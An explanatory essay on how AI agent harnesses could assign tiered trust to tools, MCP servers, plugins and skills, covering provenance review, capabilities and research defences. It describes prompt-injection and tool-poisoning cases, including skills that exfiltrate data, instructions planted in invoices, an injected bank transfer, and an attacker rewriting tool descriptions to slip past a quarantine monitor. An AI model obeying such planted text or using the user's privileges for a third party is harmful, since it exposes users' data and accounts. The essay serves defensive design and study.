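# Tiered trust for tools, plugins and skills in AI agent harnesses

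## How extensions reach an agent and what they can do there

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by writing text and by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or sending mail. The model itself can only take in and produce text, so another program, the agent harness, assembles its input and acts on its output. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness in this sense, and so is OpenAI's Codex.

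Harnesses come with some tools, and people can add many more. An extension is anything added to a harness to expand what the agent can do. Its author may be the harness's maker, a software company, a colleague or a stranger. Tiered trust means sorting extensions into levels that determine what each one is allowed to do. Whether this is a good approach depends on how extensions get into an agent and what they can access once there.

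### One cycle of the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the cycle in OpenAI's harness. When the user types a request, Codex builds a prompt that contains the standing instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, any instructions the user has saved, and, at the end, the request itself. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

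The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or outputs a tool call, such as a command to print a project's README file. Codex executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle.

The model can only output requests for tool calls. The harness, or a program it has started or contacted, executes them, so the harness is the natural place to refuse a call. Text also stays in the prompt for a long time. Codex adds to the prompt without rewriting earlier content until the conversation grows too long, then replaces it with a shorter version. A sentence that entered with the third tool call is therefore usually still in the prompt at the thirtieth.

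### Who writes an extension, and what it brings in

The maker of the harness writes the first-party tools. Each tool adds its name, a short description and a list of expected inputs to the model's context. For example, the description of Codex's shell tool begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output". Although the maker writes the shell tool itself, the tool's purpose is to run other programs. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the agent can use the shell to run any command they could run themselves. The harness therefore has much of the power that a malicious extension might want before anyone installs an extension.

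The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting harnesses to outside programs, called servers, that offer more tools. Anyone can write a server, and the standard is very widely used. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview, when a harness connects to a server, it requests the server's tools and receives a name, a description and an input format for each. The harness combines the tools from all connected servers into one registry for the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

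A server's author supplies both the tool descriptions and the text of the results. The descriptions can change after installation because the protocol lets a server announce a new tool list during a session. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and works with what the harness sends it. A local server runs on the user's computer and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, has the same privileges as the client that launched it.

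A plugin is a bundle of extensions, often from a third party. Installing one in Claude Code can add skills, agents, MCP servers and hooks, according to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, and they need not involve the model. Red Hat's guide for plugin maintainers points out that a session-start hook runs before the user types anything, and that a plugin's scripts run with the user's full permissions. As soon as the user enables a plugin, its MCP servers start and their tools appear among the agent's standard ones, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*.

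Claude Code shows a details pane before installing a plugin. The pane lists the components of some plugins, but for others from local or custom marketplaces it shows only that Claude Code will discover them at installation. Either way, the user approves a bundle. A skill in it may invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a server, and Red Hat observes that the user hasn't agreed to any of those steps individually.

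Skills are the newest of these forms and the least like ordinary software. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference documents. Anthropic created the format and released it as the open Agent Skills standard, which many other agent products have adopted. Harness makers publish skills, companies write them for their staff, and individuals write them for themselves or for strangers.

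*SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), distinguishes skills from tools by what each contains. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and makes no decisions. A skill is defined as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition for when it applies, π is a policy that selects the next action from what the agent has seen so far, T is the condition for when it has finished, and R is the interface through which an agent or program can call it. The policy may be code or English instructions that the language model executes.

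### How a skill loads

A harness loads a skill into the context in stages. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* illustrates this with a skill for handling PDF files.

At startup the harness loads only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* specifies that this happens for every installed skill and that the text goes into the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the standing instructions. When the user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary, the request matches the description, so the model uses the shell to open SKILL.md, which adds up to about 5,000 tokens of instructions to the context. The instructions mention a separate guide to filling in forms, which the model leaves unopened because this task does not need it. If the task had called for the bundled form-filling script, the model would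 have run it through the shell, and only the script's output, not its code, would have entered the context.

The design saves space, as intended, but it also has consequences for trust. A skill's description stays in the model's context even during unrelated tasks, unless the user turns that off. The skill's author writes this description, which the model uses to decide whether to use the skill. The model can also run a script without reading it, so even a model that is good at spotting malicious code has no chance to do so unless it opens the file separately.

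Loading a skill's instructions does not by itself grant the skill permissions. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that a skill does not gain a capability by naming it in its guidance, although a harness may treat the skill's declarations as a request. They cite a Claude Code skill for saving changes to a code repository, whose header lists three git commands. If its policy honours the list, the harness pre-approves those commands for the turn that invoked the skill. The instructions can stay in the context after the approval has lapsed.

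### Why the sources merge

So a harness may hold text and code from a dozen authors. It has surprisingly little with which to keep them apart.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists clear security boundaries among the aims of giving each server its own connection. These boundaries separate the connections, but the protocol leaves each harness to manage the context that the servers provide. In the tool list that Bolin prints, the built-in shell and a weather tool from an MCP server have the same format, and a prefix in the weather tool's name is the main sign that somebody else wrote it. Claude Code holds back most MCP tool definitions until the model searches for them. This reduces the amount of third-party text in the context at any moment, but tool names and server instructions are still there from the start.

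Roles are of limited help because they mark how text entered the conversation, not who wrote it. When the model opens a skill file through the shell, the text arrives as command output, as it would from any other file. Names can also mislead, since Anthropic's Claude Code lets a project's own "code-review" skill replace the bundled skill of the same name, though plugin skills carry a prefix that prevents such clashes.

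Much of the code in extensions runs under the user's account. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. Codex confines its own shell tool with a sandbox, an enforced boundary on what running code can reach, but Bolin states that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own safeguards. How dangerous a skill is depends a good deal on where it runs. When a developer runs one through Anthropic's programming interface, it executes in a container with no network access, so a script that tries to post files to an outside address would fail there but could succeed on a laptop.

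An earlier MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), told developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution and to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they came from a trusted server. Developers still had to work out which servers to trust.

### Four terms from security

A privilege is permission to perform a kind of action on a kind of resource, such as reading the files in one folder or sending mail from a particular account.

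Ambient authority is the set of privileges a program has only because of the account it runs under. For example, a photo-resizing script started from the user's terminal can usually also open the user's tax returns, even though nobody passed it those files.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. Say that a user asks an agent to compare hotels, one hotel's page contains a line telling AI assistants to rank it first, and the agent does so. (When the planted text sits in a tool's description or other metadata, the usual name is tool poisoning.)

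A confused deputy is a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate privileges. Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance describes a case that doesn't depend on a language model making a mistake. An MCP server relays requests to another company's service, always under one fixed identity. A user approves the relay once, and the service saves that approval. An attacker then registers with the relay as a new client and gets the user to follow a link. Because the user has already approved the relay, the service skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access in the user's name. An agent that follows an injected instruction is in much the same position, because it uses the user's privileges for someone else's purpose.

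### The invoice skill

Suppose a user installs a skill from a public collection, written by a stranger who may be honest. According to its description, the skill summarises supplier invoices whenever the user asks about bills. Its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script on a folder of PDFs and turn the output into a table of suppliers, amounts and due dates. The harness also has a shell and access to the user's email.

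The skill only needs to read one folder, run one script and return some text, but it can do much more. If the harness runs the script unconfined, the script can read whatever the user can read and open network connections, and the model receives only what the script prints. The skill's written instructions can't do anything by themselves, but the model that follows them can call the shell and the mail tool, so an instruction to send a copy of the table elsewhere would use access that nobody gave the skill. The invoices also come from outsiders, so a supplier who has never heard of the skill can put a sentence addressed to AI assistants into a PDF, and even a script with no malicious code will extract it and pass it to the model.

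Whether an action is improper depends on the user's request as well as the skill. Sending mail is part of the job if the user writes "summarise these and send the table to my accountant", but not if the user only asks what is due this month. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a sensitive action as over-privileged when the user's request does not authorise it, or when the task would be complete without it. The paper reports a real skill that fails on both counts. Its declared purpose is to track and chart periods of concentrated work, but its instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer, its network settings and its command history.

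Anthropic advises people to use only skills they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic. The invoice skill meets neither condition. The advice is sound, but following it means giving up everything the wider community has written. Public collections exist because many users don't want to give that up.

The harness can decide what to let the invoice skill do in four broad ways. It can go by origin and review, giving more privileges to a skill from the harness's maker, or one that a marketplace has checked, than to a stranger's upload. It can disregard the author and give every extension only the powers its job needs, which here means access to a single folder and no network. Capability systems, in which a program can use only the resources it holds an explicit reference to, are the strictest version of this approach. The harness can also make privileges depend on the data involved, so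 that an agent that has just read an outsider's invoice can no longer send mail without a check. Or it can judge each action as it comes, by asking the user, running an automatic check or relying on refusals trained into the model.

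## Granting privileges by origin and review

A harness can set an extension's privileges according to who made it and which checks it has passed. One reason to do so is that a skill is hard to judge by its files alone. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes a tool as verifiable before use, because it has a fixed schema of inputs and outputs, but a skill as only partly verifiable. A skill's instructions leave choices to the model, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do under them. When the files don't show whether a skill is safe, its author's identity is useful evidence. A company with paying customers has far more to lose if its plugin steals passwords than an anonymous account opened yesterday does.

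The case for granting privileges to first-party tools is even stronger. The user already relies on the harness's maker for the program that executes every tool call, so trusting a built-in tool such as the file reader doesn't require trusting anyone new. A dishonest maker could do harm through the harness itself.

Review also saves labour. One reviewer can spend a day checking a plugin that thousands of people will install, few of whom would have read even its instructions. A decision about one publisher can also cover many files, because malicious uploads cluster by publisher. *Agent Skills for Large Language Models* (Xu and Yan, 2026) cites a set of 157 confirmed malicious skills, 54.1% of which came from a single actor.

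Tiers let a marketplace admit a stranger's skill at a low trust level and raise the level later. If the marketplace used all this evidence only to accept or reject skills, it would have to either turn away most strangers' work or admit it with full privileges.

### Four gates and four tiers

Xu and Yan's proposal, published in February 2026, sends each skill through four gates in order.

1. Static analysis examines the files without running them. It matches them against patterns of known vulnerabilities and scans the dependencies, meaning the other packages that the skill relies on.
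2. A language model compares the skill's declared purpose with its actual instructions. A weather skill that tells the agent to collect login keys should fail here.
3. The skill runs in a sandbox, which can reveal effects that the files didn't, such as an unexpected network connection.
4. The skill submits a manifest of the tools, file paths and network access it needs, and the reviewer compares this with what it did in the sandbox.

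The second gate exists because conventional scanners are poor at reading prose. Jiang and colleagues explain that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, labels some harmful written instructions benign because, in isolation, they are ordinary text. A language model can catch these, but it has to read the attacker's text and so may be open to prompt injection. The fourth gate depends heavily on the third. If a script misbehaves only on a certain date, or only when it finds a cryptocurrency wallet, a short sandbox run may record nothing that contradicts the manifest.

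A skill's tier, from T1 to T4, depends on its provenance and the gates it passes. An unvetted community skill is placed at T1, and a vendor-certified skill at T4, which grants full capabilities. Skills at T1 and T2 are never allowed to run scripts. Xu and Yan justify this restriction with a scan of 31,132 skills, in which those that bundled scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability as those that didn't.

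A skill's tier can change after installation. The harness monitors each skill as it runs, and demotes or removes it if it makes unexpected tool calls or tests the limits of its permissions. A skill with a clean history can be promoted, though an attacker can exploit this by behaving well until the promotion. The paper compares the approach to the reputation systems of software package managers. It presents the framework as a design and reports no tests of it.

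### Reading can turn into acting

Jiang and colleagues also propose four tiers, but theirs are levels of access, defined by what the agent may load or execute, whereas Xu and Yan derive a grade from a skill's history. The tier numbers therefore don't correspond exactly, even where the rows look alike.

| Tier | Xu and Yan | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unvetted community skills, with no tools or scripts | Agent sees the name and description only |
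| 2 | Instructions, but no scripts | Agent loads the instructions |
| 3 | Scripts allowed | Skill acts, with approval for each action or inside a constrained sandbox |
| 4 | Vendor-certified skills, with full capabilities | Skill acts without approval for each action, within preset limits and under monitoring |

Jiang and colleagues propose starting every untrusted skill at Tier 1 and requiring verified provenance before it moves up. A skill can move from Tier 3 to Tier 4 after behaving reliably over several supervised runs, and one safety violation should lower its tier.

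Tier 2 is the doubtful step because even if the harness loads a skill's instructions but refuses to run its scripts, the model can still carry out those instructions with its own shell and mail tool. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Tier 2 isolates a skill only if the harness loads the instructions in a read-only mode and puts tool use behind a separate approval channel. Otherwise it degrades to Tier 3, or arguably to something closer to Tier 4 if the user has already approved the shell for everything.

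This makes an inconsistency in Xu and Yan's paper matter. In one passage, they load a T1 skill's instructions but block all tools. In another, they expose only the skill's name and description at T1 and withhold the instructions until T2. The second version is safer but still carries some risk, because the model also reads the description. Jiang and colleagues warn that a description could contain a trick to get the skill loaded at a higher tier, and they want the harness, not anything the skill supplies, to control every change of tier.

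Badhe and colleagues write the check that a harness would make before activating a skill as a formula:

A(xₜ, g) = 1 ⟹ Tₛ ⊆ T_permitted(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the agent's state at time t, g is its goal, and A equals 1 when the skill activates. Tₛ is the set of tools the skill declares, and T_permitted is the set that the current context permits. A skill may activate only if every tool it declares is permitted. But a skill that declares no tools always passes this check, because the empty set is a subset of every set, and its text can still lead the model to use tools that the user allowed for other purposes. Because the check relies on the skill's own declaration, the harness also has to check the tool calls themselves.

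### What a signature, a pin and a review establish

A harness that assigns trust by origin must verify that an extension comes from its claimed author. The author can sign the package by running it through a calculation that uses a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these contents. Microsoft's AgentMesh toolkit, for example, lets developers sign plugin manifests and verifies a plugin's integrity before installation.

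A valid signature rules out tampering between author and user, but it doesn't show that the author is honest or competent. A thief who copies the secret key can sign malware with it. The user also needs some reason to believe that the public key belongs to the company named on it.

Pinning fixes an installed extension to one exact version. In a git repository, the usual pin is a commit SHA, an identifier calculated from the contents and history that changes if the files are altered. Jiang and colleagues recommend pinning because it prevents a compromised update from reaching every user automatically. Pinning also blocks automatic security fixes.

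A pin covers only what is in the package. A plugin may include only the web address of a remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and the server's operator can replace the program at that address at any time. Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, have a similar problem. The MCP registry lets publishers identify an image by a tag, such as 1.0.0, or by a digest. A publisher can often move a tag to a different image, but not a digest, which is calculated from the image itself. Anthropic's marketplace format also lets a command generate a plugin's folder on the user's machine, and pinning the marketplace to a commit SHA would not keep that command's output from changing.

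Of these mechanisms, only review involves looking for harm. Phials' *Community plugin trust model*, the documentation of an application that runs community plugins, is unusually specific about what review establishes. Reviewing a plugin's registry entry and repository establishes the plugin's identity, who owns the repository and where others can inspect the source, but it doesn't prove that every release is harmless. A review covers one version at one time, so unless the plugin is pinned to that version, the review no longer applies after the next update.

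### How registries and directories sort publishers

The official MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers, mostly checks that publishers control the names they use. According to its README on pkg.go.dev, to publish a server as io.github.domdomegg/my-cool-mcp, a person must log in to GitHub as domdomegg or publish from an automated job in that account's repositories. To publish under me.adamjones, they must prove control of the web domain adamjones.me. For container images, the registry also requires an annotation inside the image that matches the server's registered name, so a publisher can't list an image that somebody else controls.

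The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry leave the scanning of server code to others, including the marketplaces that build on the registry. They remove malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers, but under the registry's moderation policy users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". *The State of MCP Registries*, an analysis by the security company SafeDep, attributes the registry's lack of polish partly to the amount of unchecked data in it.

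A harness that raised an extension's tier because it appears in this registry would be granting trust because the publisher controls a name. This is useful when a bank publishes a server under its own domain, because the user already knows the bank, but for a stranger's server it shows only that the stranger owns a domain.

Anthropic sorts Claude Code plugins by who developed them and how they were reviewed. Its plugin directory has one folder for plugins developed by its staff and another for plugins from partners and the community, which must meet quality and security standards. A separate community marketplace, which users have to add by hand, holds third-party plugins that have passed automated validation and safety screening. Anthropic pins each of these to a commit. In its web directory, an "Anthropic Verified" badge marks plugins that have had quality and safety review beyond the basic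 automated review. On the page explaining the badge, Anthropic also tells users that there are limits to what it can review.

Anthropic reserves a list of marketplace names for official use and blocks imitations such as "official-claude-plugins". Claude Code checks the name again each time it loads a marketplace, so a third party that registered a name before Anthropic reserved it can no longer reach users under that name.

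These measures make it harder to pass off a stranger's plugin as Anthropic's, but they are weaker evidence of what a plugin will do. Anthropic's *Claude Code Plugins Directory* opens by warning that the company cannot verify that plugins will work as intended or that they won't change. The grades also aren't trust tiers in Xu and Yan's sense. They affect where a plugin appears and how a user adds it, but once it is installed, its scripts run with the user's full permissions, as Red Hat's guide for maintainers warned.

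### Trust in Agent Plugins 1.0

A shared plugin format would be a natural place to record a trust tier, or at least the evidence for one. Agent Plugins 1.0, released on 6 August 2026, packages skills and MCP servers so that one plugin works in every compatible harness. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), the format's publishers included AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere (which makes the Cursor code editor), and Google joined as a core maintainer on the day of release.

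The Agent Plugins specification contains no trust tiers. It allows ten fields at the top level of a plugin's manifest and requires only two, the version of the format and the plugin's name. The optional fields include a description, an author, a licence and keywords, but none covers permissions or signatures. If a plugin's author adds a "permissions" field, clients must report it as unknown and otherwise ignore it. The author field doesn't establish provenance, because anyone can type a company's name into it, and clients must not reject a manifest merely because the author's email address isn't a recognisable one.

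A harness maker may define its own permission data in a reserved part of the manifest, but other harnesses will ignore it. So the manifest that Xu and Yan's fourth gate examines has no portable form. Each harness maker that wanted such a manifest would have to design it and persuade plugin authors to fill it in.

The specification requires a harness to reject file paths in the package that lead outside the plugin's folder. This prevents some attacks when the plugin loads, but according to the specification, the rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", such as a local MCP server. Before starting the server, the harness is allowed but not required to remove sensitive environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. Lens, whose software uses the format, tells its users that installing a plugin amounts to running the plugin's code.

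The omission was deliberate. Kirschner (2026), a core maintainer, writes in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that publisher identity, provenance, signatures and organisational policy are left to each client. The Agent Plugins guide for implementers adds permission prompts and sandboxing to the list. A reasonable argument for this is that harnesses differ in how they confine code and ask for approval, so a format that imposed one security model might have had far fewer adopters. Kirschner gives a similar reason for leaving out hooks, which don't yet have a consistent security model across clients. API Evangelist, in an outside review, notes that the project lists a trust model and signature verification among its open questions.

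For now, trust depends on the individual harness. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a practitioner's account of Codex CLI 0.147.0, reports that the CLI doesn't sign skill files or pin them by their contents. The CLI also applies its sandbox to a whole session, so trusted and untrusted plugins in the same session have identical permissions. Even if a harness like this sorted plugins into tiers, it couldn't enforce those tiers within a session. Vaughan advises users to run trusted and untrusted plugins in separate sessions.

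The format isn't universal either. API Evangelist points out that Anthropic is on neither the steering committee nor the list of compatible clients. Apache Magpie, a collection of skills, includes two kinds of manifest because no single kind works everywhere.

### A test in the browser

In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a system of trust labels and attacked it. They worked with WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools, such as a shop's "checkout" tool, to an agent in the browser. Browsers separate websites by origin, roughly the site's address, and treat all scripts loaded into a page as part of that page's origin, including advertising and analytics scripts from other companies. Under the draft standard, any script on the page can register a tool, or remove or replace another script's tool.

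WebMCP-Phalanx gives each script that registers a tool a capability, an unforgeable credential that it must present to change or remove that tool later. The system then assigns one of three labels:

- Green tools have a verified origin and behave as declared. The agent may use them directly.
- Yellow tools have a verified origin but declare that they change something in their surroundings. They get a light check of their text first.
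- Red tools lack a legitimate origin, or the browser has caught them breaking their declaration, for instance by sending data out while claiming to be read-only. The system quarantines or blocks them.

Origin has a veto. However harmless a tool's account of itself, it can't rise above red without a valid credential.

Attempts by one script to overwrite or remove another script's legitimate tool succeeded in all 20 runs without the credentials and in none of 20 with them. The labels had almost no effect on prompt injection. When the attacker hid instructions in a tool's description, the attack succeeded in 69 of 80 runs with no defence and in 71 of 80 with labels alone. When the instructions were in the text that a tool returned, the attack succeeded in 42 runs with no defence and in 38 with labels alone.

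The veto never applied, because the attacker was a compromised advertising or analytics script on the legitimate site. It registered its own tool and received a valid credential like any other script, so its origin was verified. Lee and colleagues note that a capability proves only that the holder possesses it and doesn't establish the holder's identity. The label also couldn't account for malicious text the tool returned, because the system sets the label when a script registers the tool, and that text doesn't exist until the tool runs.

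Reading the content was much more effective. Lee and colleagues added a quarantine agent, a second language model that inspects tool descriptions and results but can't call tools. With it, successful attacks through descriptions fell to 0 of 80, and those through returned text fell to 2 of 80. The main agent completed 56 of 80 tasks in the description test, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an attacker who knew the quarantine agent's prompt and could see which attempts worked got past it with 15 of 16 descriptions, usually after one rewrite. The attacker moved the lure into the tool's name, which the main agent acted on before the inspection had finished.

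In another of their experiments, a tool on one page returned text instructing the agent to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool at that point lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. The rate fell to zero when the system also withdrew trust from that text. A harness that demotes a skill after a violation faces the same risk, because the skill's instructions may already be in the model's context.

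Lee and colleagues propose that browsers identify individual scripts and that websites declare which ones they trust, because a browser can see that a site loaded a script but not whether the site trusts it. They tested neither proposal. Their prototype emulated the browser's part in JavaScript, so the results come from a weaker setting than a real browser. But the veto's failure doesn't depend on the emulation, and it can also happen outside browsers. When a reputable company signs a plugin that includes a stranger's library, the signature covers the library too, and so does a tier based on the company's name.

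### The invoice skill at the gates

The invoice skill comes from a stranger, so it begins at T1 under Xu and Yan's framework. Suppose it works as described. Static analysis of its PDF text-extraction script may flag an outdated library, which the author then replaces. The language model at the second gate finds that the instructions match the stated purpose of summarising supplier invoices. In the sandbox, the script reads a folder of sample PDFs, prints some text and opens no network connection. The manifest requests one folder, one script and no network access, which matches the behaviour recorded in the sandbox.

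The gates check much more thoroughly than most users would, and a dishonest version could fail at several of them. An instruction to send a copy of the table to an outside address doesn't belong in a summary, so the second gate should catch it. If the script itself sent the file, the third gate might record the connection, and the fourth would detect that the manifest didn't list it.

It is less clear which privileges the honest skill should get. It depends on a script, and skills at T1 and T2 may not run scripts, so at those levels it is safe but can't do its job. T3 lets the script run but doesn't restrict what it does. The manifest limits this skill to a single folder, but only if the harness enforces the manifest after the review.

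The gates can't catch an instruction that a supplier plants in an invoice, because the invoice didn't exist at the time of the review. Jiang and colleagues observe that such an attack bypasses checks on the skill entirely, since nobody has tampered with the skill. A vendor-certified invoice skill at T4 would pass on the same instruction while running with full capabilities.

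## Giving each extension only named powers

A malicious supplier can exploit even a certified invoice skill because the skill can do far more than summarise invoices. One remedy is to give each skill only the powers its job requires, whoever wrote it. If the invoice skill can read one folder and do nothing else, a dishonest author or supplier can't achieve much through it, and nobody has to decide in advance which of them to distrust.

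This approach draws on two ideas from early operating systems research. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges needed to do the job. The second idea is the capability, a term Dennis and Van Horn introduced in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, according to the *Bibliographical Notes* of an operating systems textbook.

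A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an unforgeable ticket. An access control list, the more familiar alternative, belongs to a resource and names everyone who may use it.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes the incident that convinced him capabilities were necessary. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a system directory named SYSX. It stored statistics about how people used the programming language in a file there named STAT, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

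Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of BILL, the billing file, which was in SYSX too. The user had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let the debugging output overwrite the billing data.

*The Confused Deputy*, a teaching version of the story from the University of Texas at Austin, replaces the directory-wide permission with an access list for each file. The same request then has a different result.

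| Step | With access lists | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for debugging output | Passes the name of a file | Passes a capability to a file the user can write to |
| Compiler writes the output | System checks whether the compiler may write to that file | Compiler uses the capability it received |
| User tries to overwrite BILL | The name is enough, because the compiler has permission | User has no capability to BILL, so can't pass one |
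| Compiler records statistics | Writes to STAT by name | Uses its own capability to STAT |

Stricter permissions would have protected the billing file at Tymshare, which the compiler didn't need to write to, but not STAT, which it did. Hardy warns that STAT must be protected as well. Least privilege limits which files the compiler can damage by mistake. Capabilities also make the compiler use the user's right when it writes to the user's file and its own right when it writes to its own file.

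Tymshare first tried a less drastic repair, a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

### Narrowing, delegation and revocation

A program that has a capability can pass it to another program (delegation) and can weaken it first (narrowing). In Dennis and Van Horn's design, each running program had a list of its capabilities. The GRANT operation copied a capability into a subordinate program's list with whatever access rights the superior specified, so a program that could read and write a file could give a helper read access alone. The UNGRANT operation deleted the capability from the helper's list (revocation). *Early Capability Architectures* lists both operations.

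Revocation is harder once the helper has passed copies of a capability to others. Access lists make it easier, because a file's owner can see who has access and delete a name. Capability systems usually solve the problem by handing out a go-between that forwards requests to the file, as *Capability Myths Demolished* describes. When the owner switches off the go-between, every copy stops working.

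Miller also developed capabilities within programming languages, and Habitat Chronicles (2017) recommends his doctoral thesis for a long treatment of the subject. In an object-capability language, a reference to an object is the capability, and code can use only the objects it created or received. A plugin written in such a language could receive an object that sends mail to a single address. It could not email anyone else unless other code passed it the general mail tool.

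Most scripts in today's skills and plugins run with ambient authority. In 2026, several research groups published systems that restrict these scripts more tightly.

### Expiring tokens and a falling ceiling

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools by what they do, regardless of who wrote them, into five risk tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At the start of a session, the harness issues a token for each tool the agent may use. In the tests, each token expired after 600 seconds or 50 uses, whichever came first.

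Lin and colleagues credit Dennis and Van Horn as the inspiration for these tokens, which are less specific than Hardy's capabilities. A token for the mail tool doesn't name a recipient, and it belongs to the agent's session rather than to one extension. A malicious skill and the user's own request can therefore draw on the same 50 messages for ten minutes.

The harness also signs each tool's description at registration and blocks calls to the tool if the description changes. This catches later tampering but doesn't check the original description.

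The design's most unusual feature is a ceiling on the tiers the agent may use. A separate model examines suspicious calls, and when it attributes one to prompt injection, the harness restores its last saved state and lowers the ceiling by one tier. The first detection disables destructive tools and the second disables network tools. This order doesn't help against data theft, because network tools still work after the first detection. After five safe actions in a row, the ceiling rises by one tier.

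Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, with simulated tools, under five kinds of attack and with no attack. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without extended reasoning, in three types of harness. The attack success rate fell in all six combinations, by 16.5 to 24.7 percentage points. In the simplest harness, without extended reasoning, it fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. Adding only a safety policy to the prompt reduced it to 38.7%.

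Task completion, which here means giving any meaningful response, fell by no more than one point in two of the harnesses. In the third, where a critic reviews the main agent's proposed actions, completion without extended reasoning fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to unsafe actions being blocked. Completion in that harness also fell when there was no attack, from 81.5% to 69.5%.

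It is hard to tell how much the tiers and tokens contributed, because the results cover the whole system, which also filters incoming text, checks tool calls with a judge model and undoes changes after an attack.

### A manifest that the harness enforces

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a manifest to grant powers to individual skills, and the harness checks the agent's tool calls against it. In Xu and Yan's framework, a manifest is instead evidence for a reviewer.

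Harnesses use different names for the same tool, so SkillGuard first translates each call into a standard permission, such as READ_FILE or POST_WEB. A manifest entry can allow a permission, deny it or require the user's confirmation. It can also narrow the permission, for example to files in the current workspace. To test the set of standard permissions, two SkillGuard authors went through 1,260 public skills and listed the resources that the instructions told an agent to act on. The set covered all but one of 1,408 mentions.

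Shell commands need extra analysis because a single command can read files, install software and contact a server. SkillGuard sends the command and any scripts it references to a small read-only agent, which works out which permissions they require. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. In one test case, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The backup script tried to send the document to an outside server. That required the POST_WEB permission, which the manifest didn't list, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

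The main experiment used 50 skills, each with a benign version and two altered versions. One alteration blended a malicious instruction into the skill's text, and the other inserted it without disguising it. The table gives results without SkillGuard, then with it.

| Harness and model | Success of blended attacks | Success of blunt attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
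| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The entire loss in completed tasks came from Codex CLI, which finished 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions that the legitimate work needed. Codex CLI also took almost twice as long on average.

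These figures could understate the protection, because the researchers approved every permission a manifest declared, and a real user might refuse some. But the researchers also wrote the manifests themselves, from the honest versions of the skills, whereas the publisher of a malicious skill would normally write its manifest and could declare web access.

Some attacks succeeded without any undeclared permission. One used a malicious instruction to make the agent forward every message in the user's inbox to an outside address. The skill was meant to send email, so its manifest already allowed the necessary network calls. The compiler had the same problem with STAT, a file it had good reason to write to. Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to specific domains or web addresses. That would stop an email skill from contacting an unapproved server, but the harness would also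 have to restrict recipients to stop the forwarding.

### Powers that change with the request

The same action, such as mailing the invoice table, can be proper under one request and excessive under another, which a fixed list of permissions can't account for. Wu and colleagues therefore designed SkillScope to apply least privilege to each request.

SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, picks out suspicious ones and generates user requests that should trigger them. It runs each request twice, the second time with the suspicious action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still met the user's goal. In a scan of 68,312 public skills, Wu and colleagues confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, or just under 10%.

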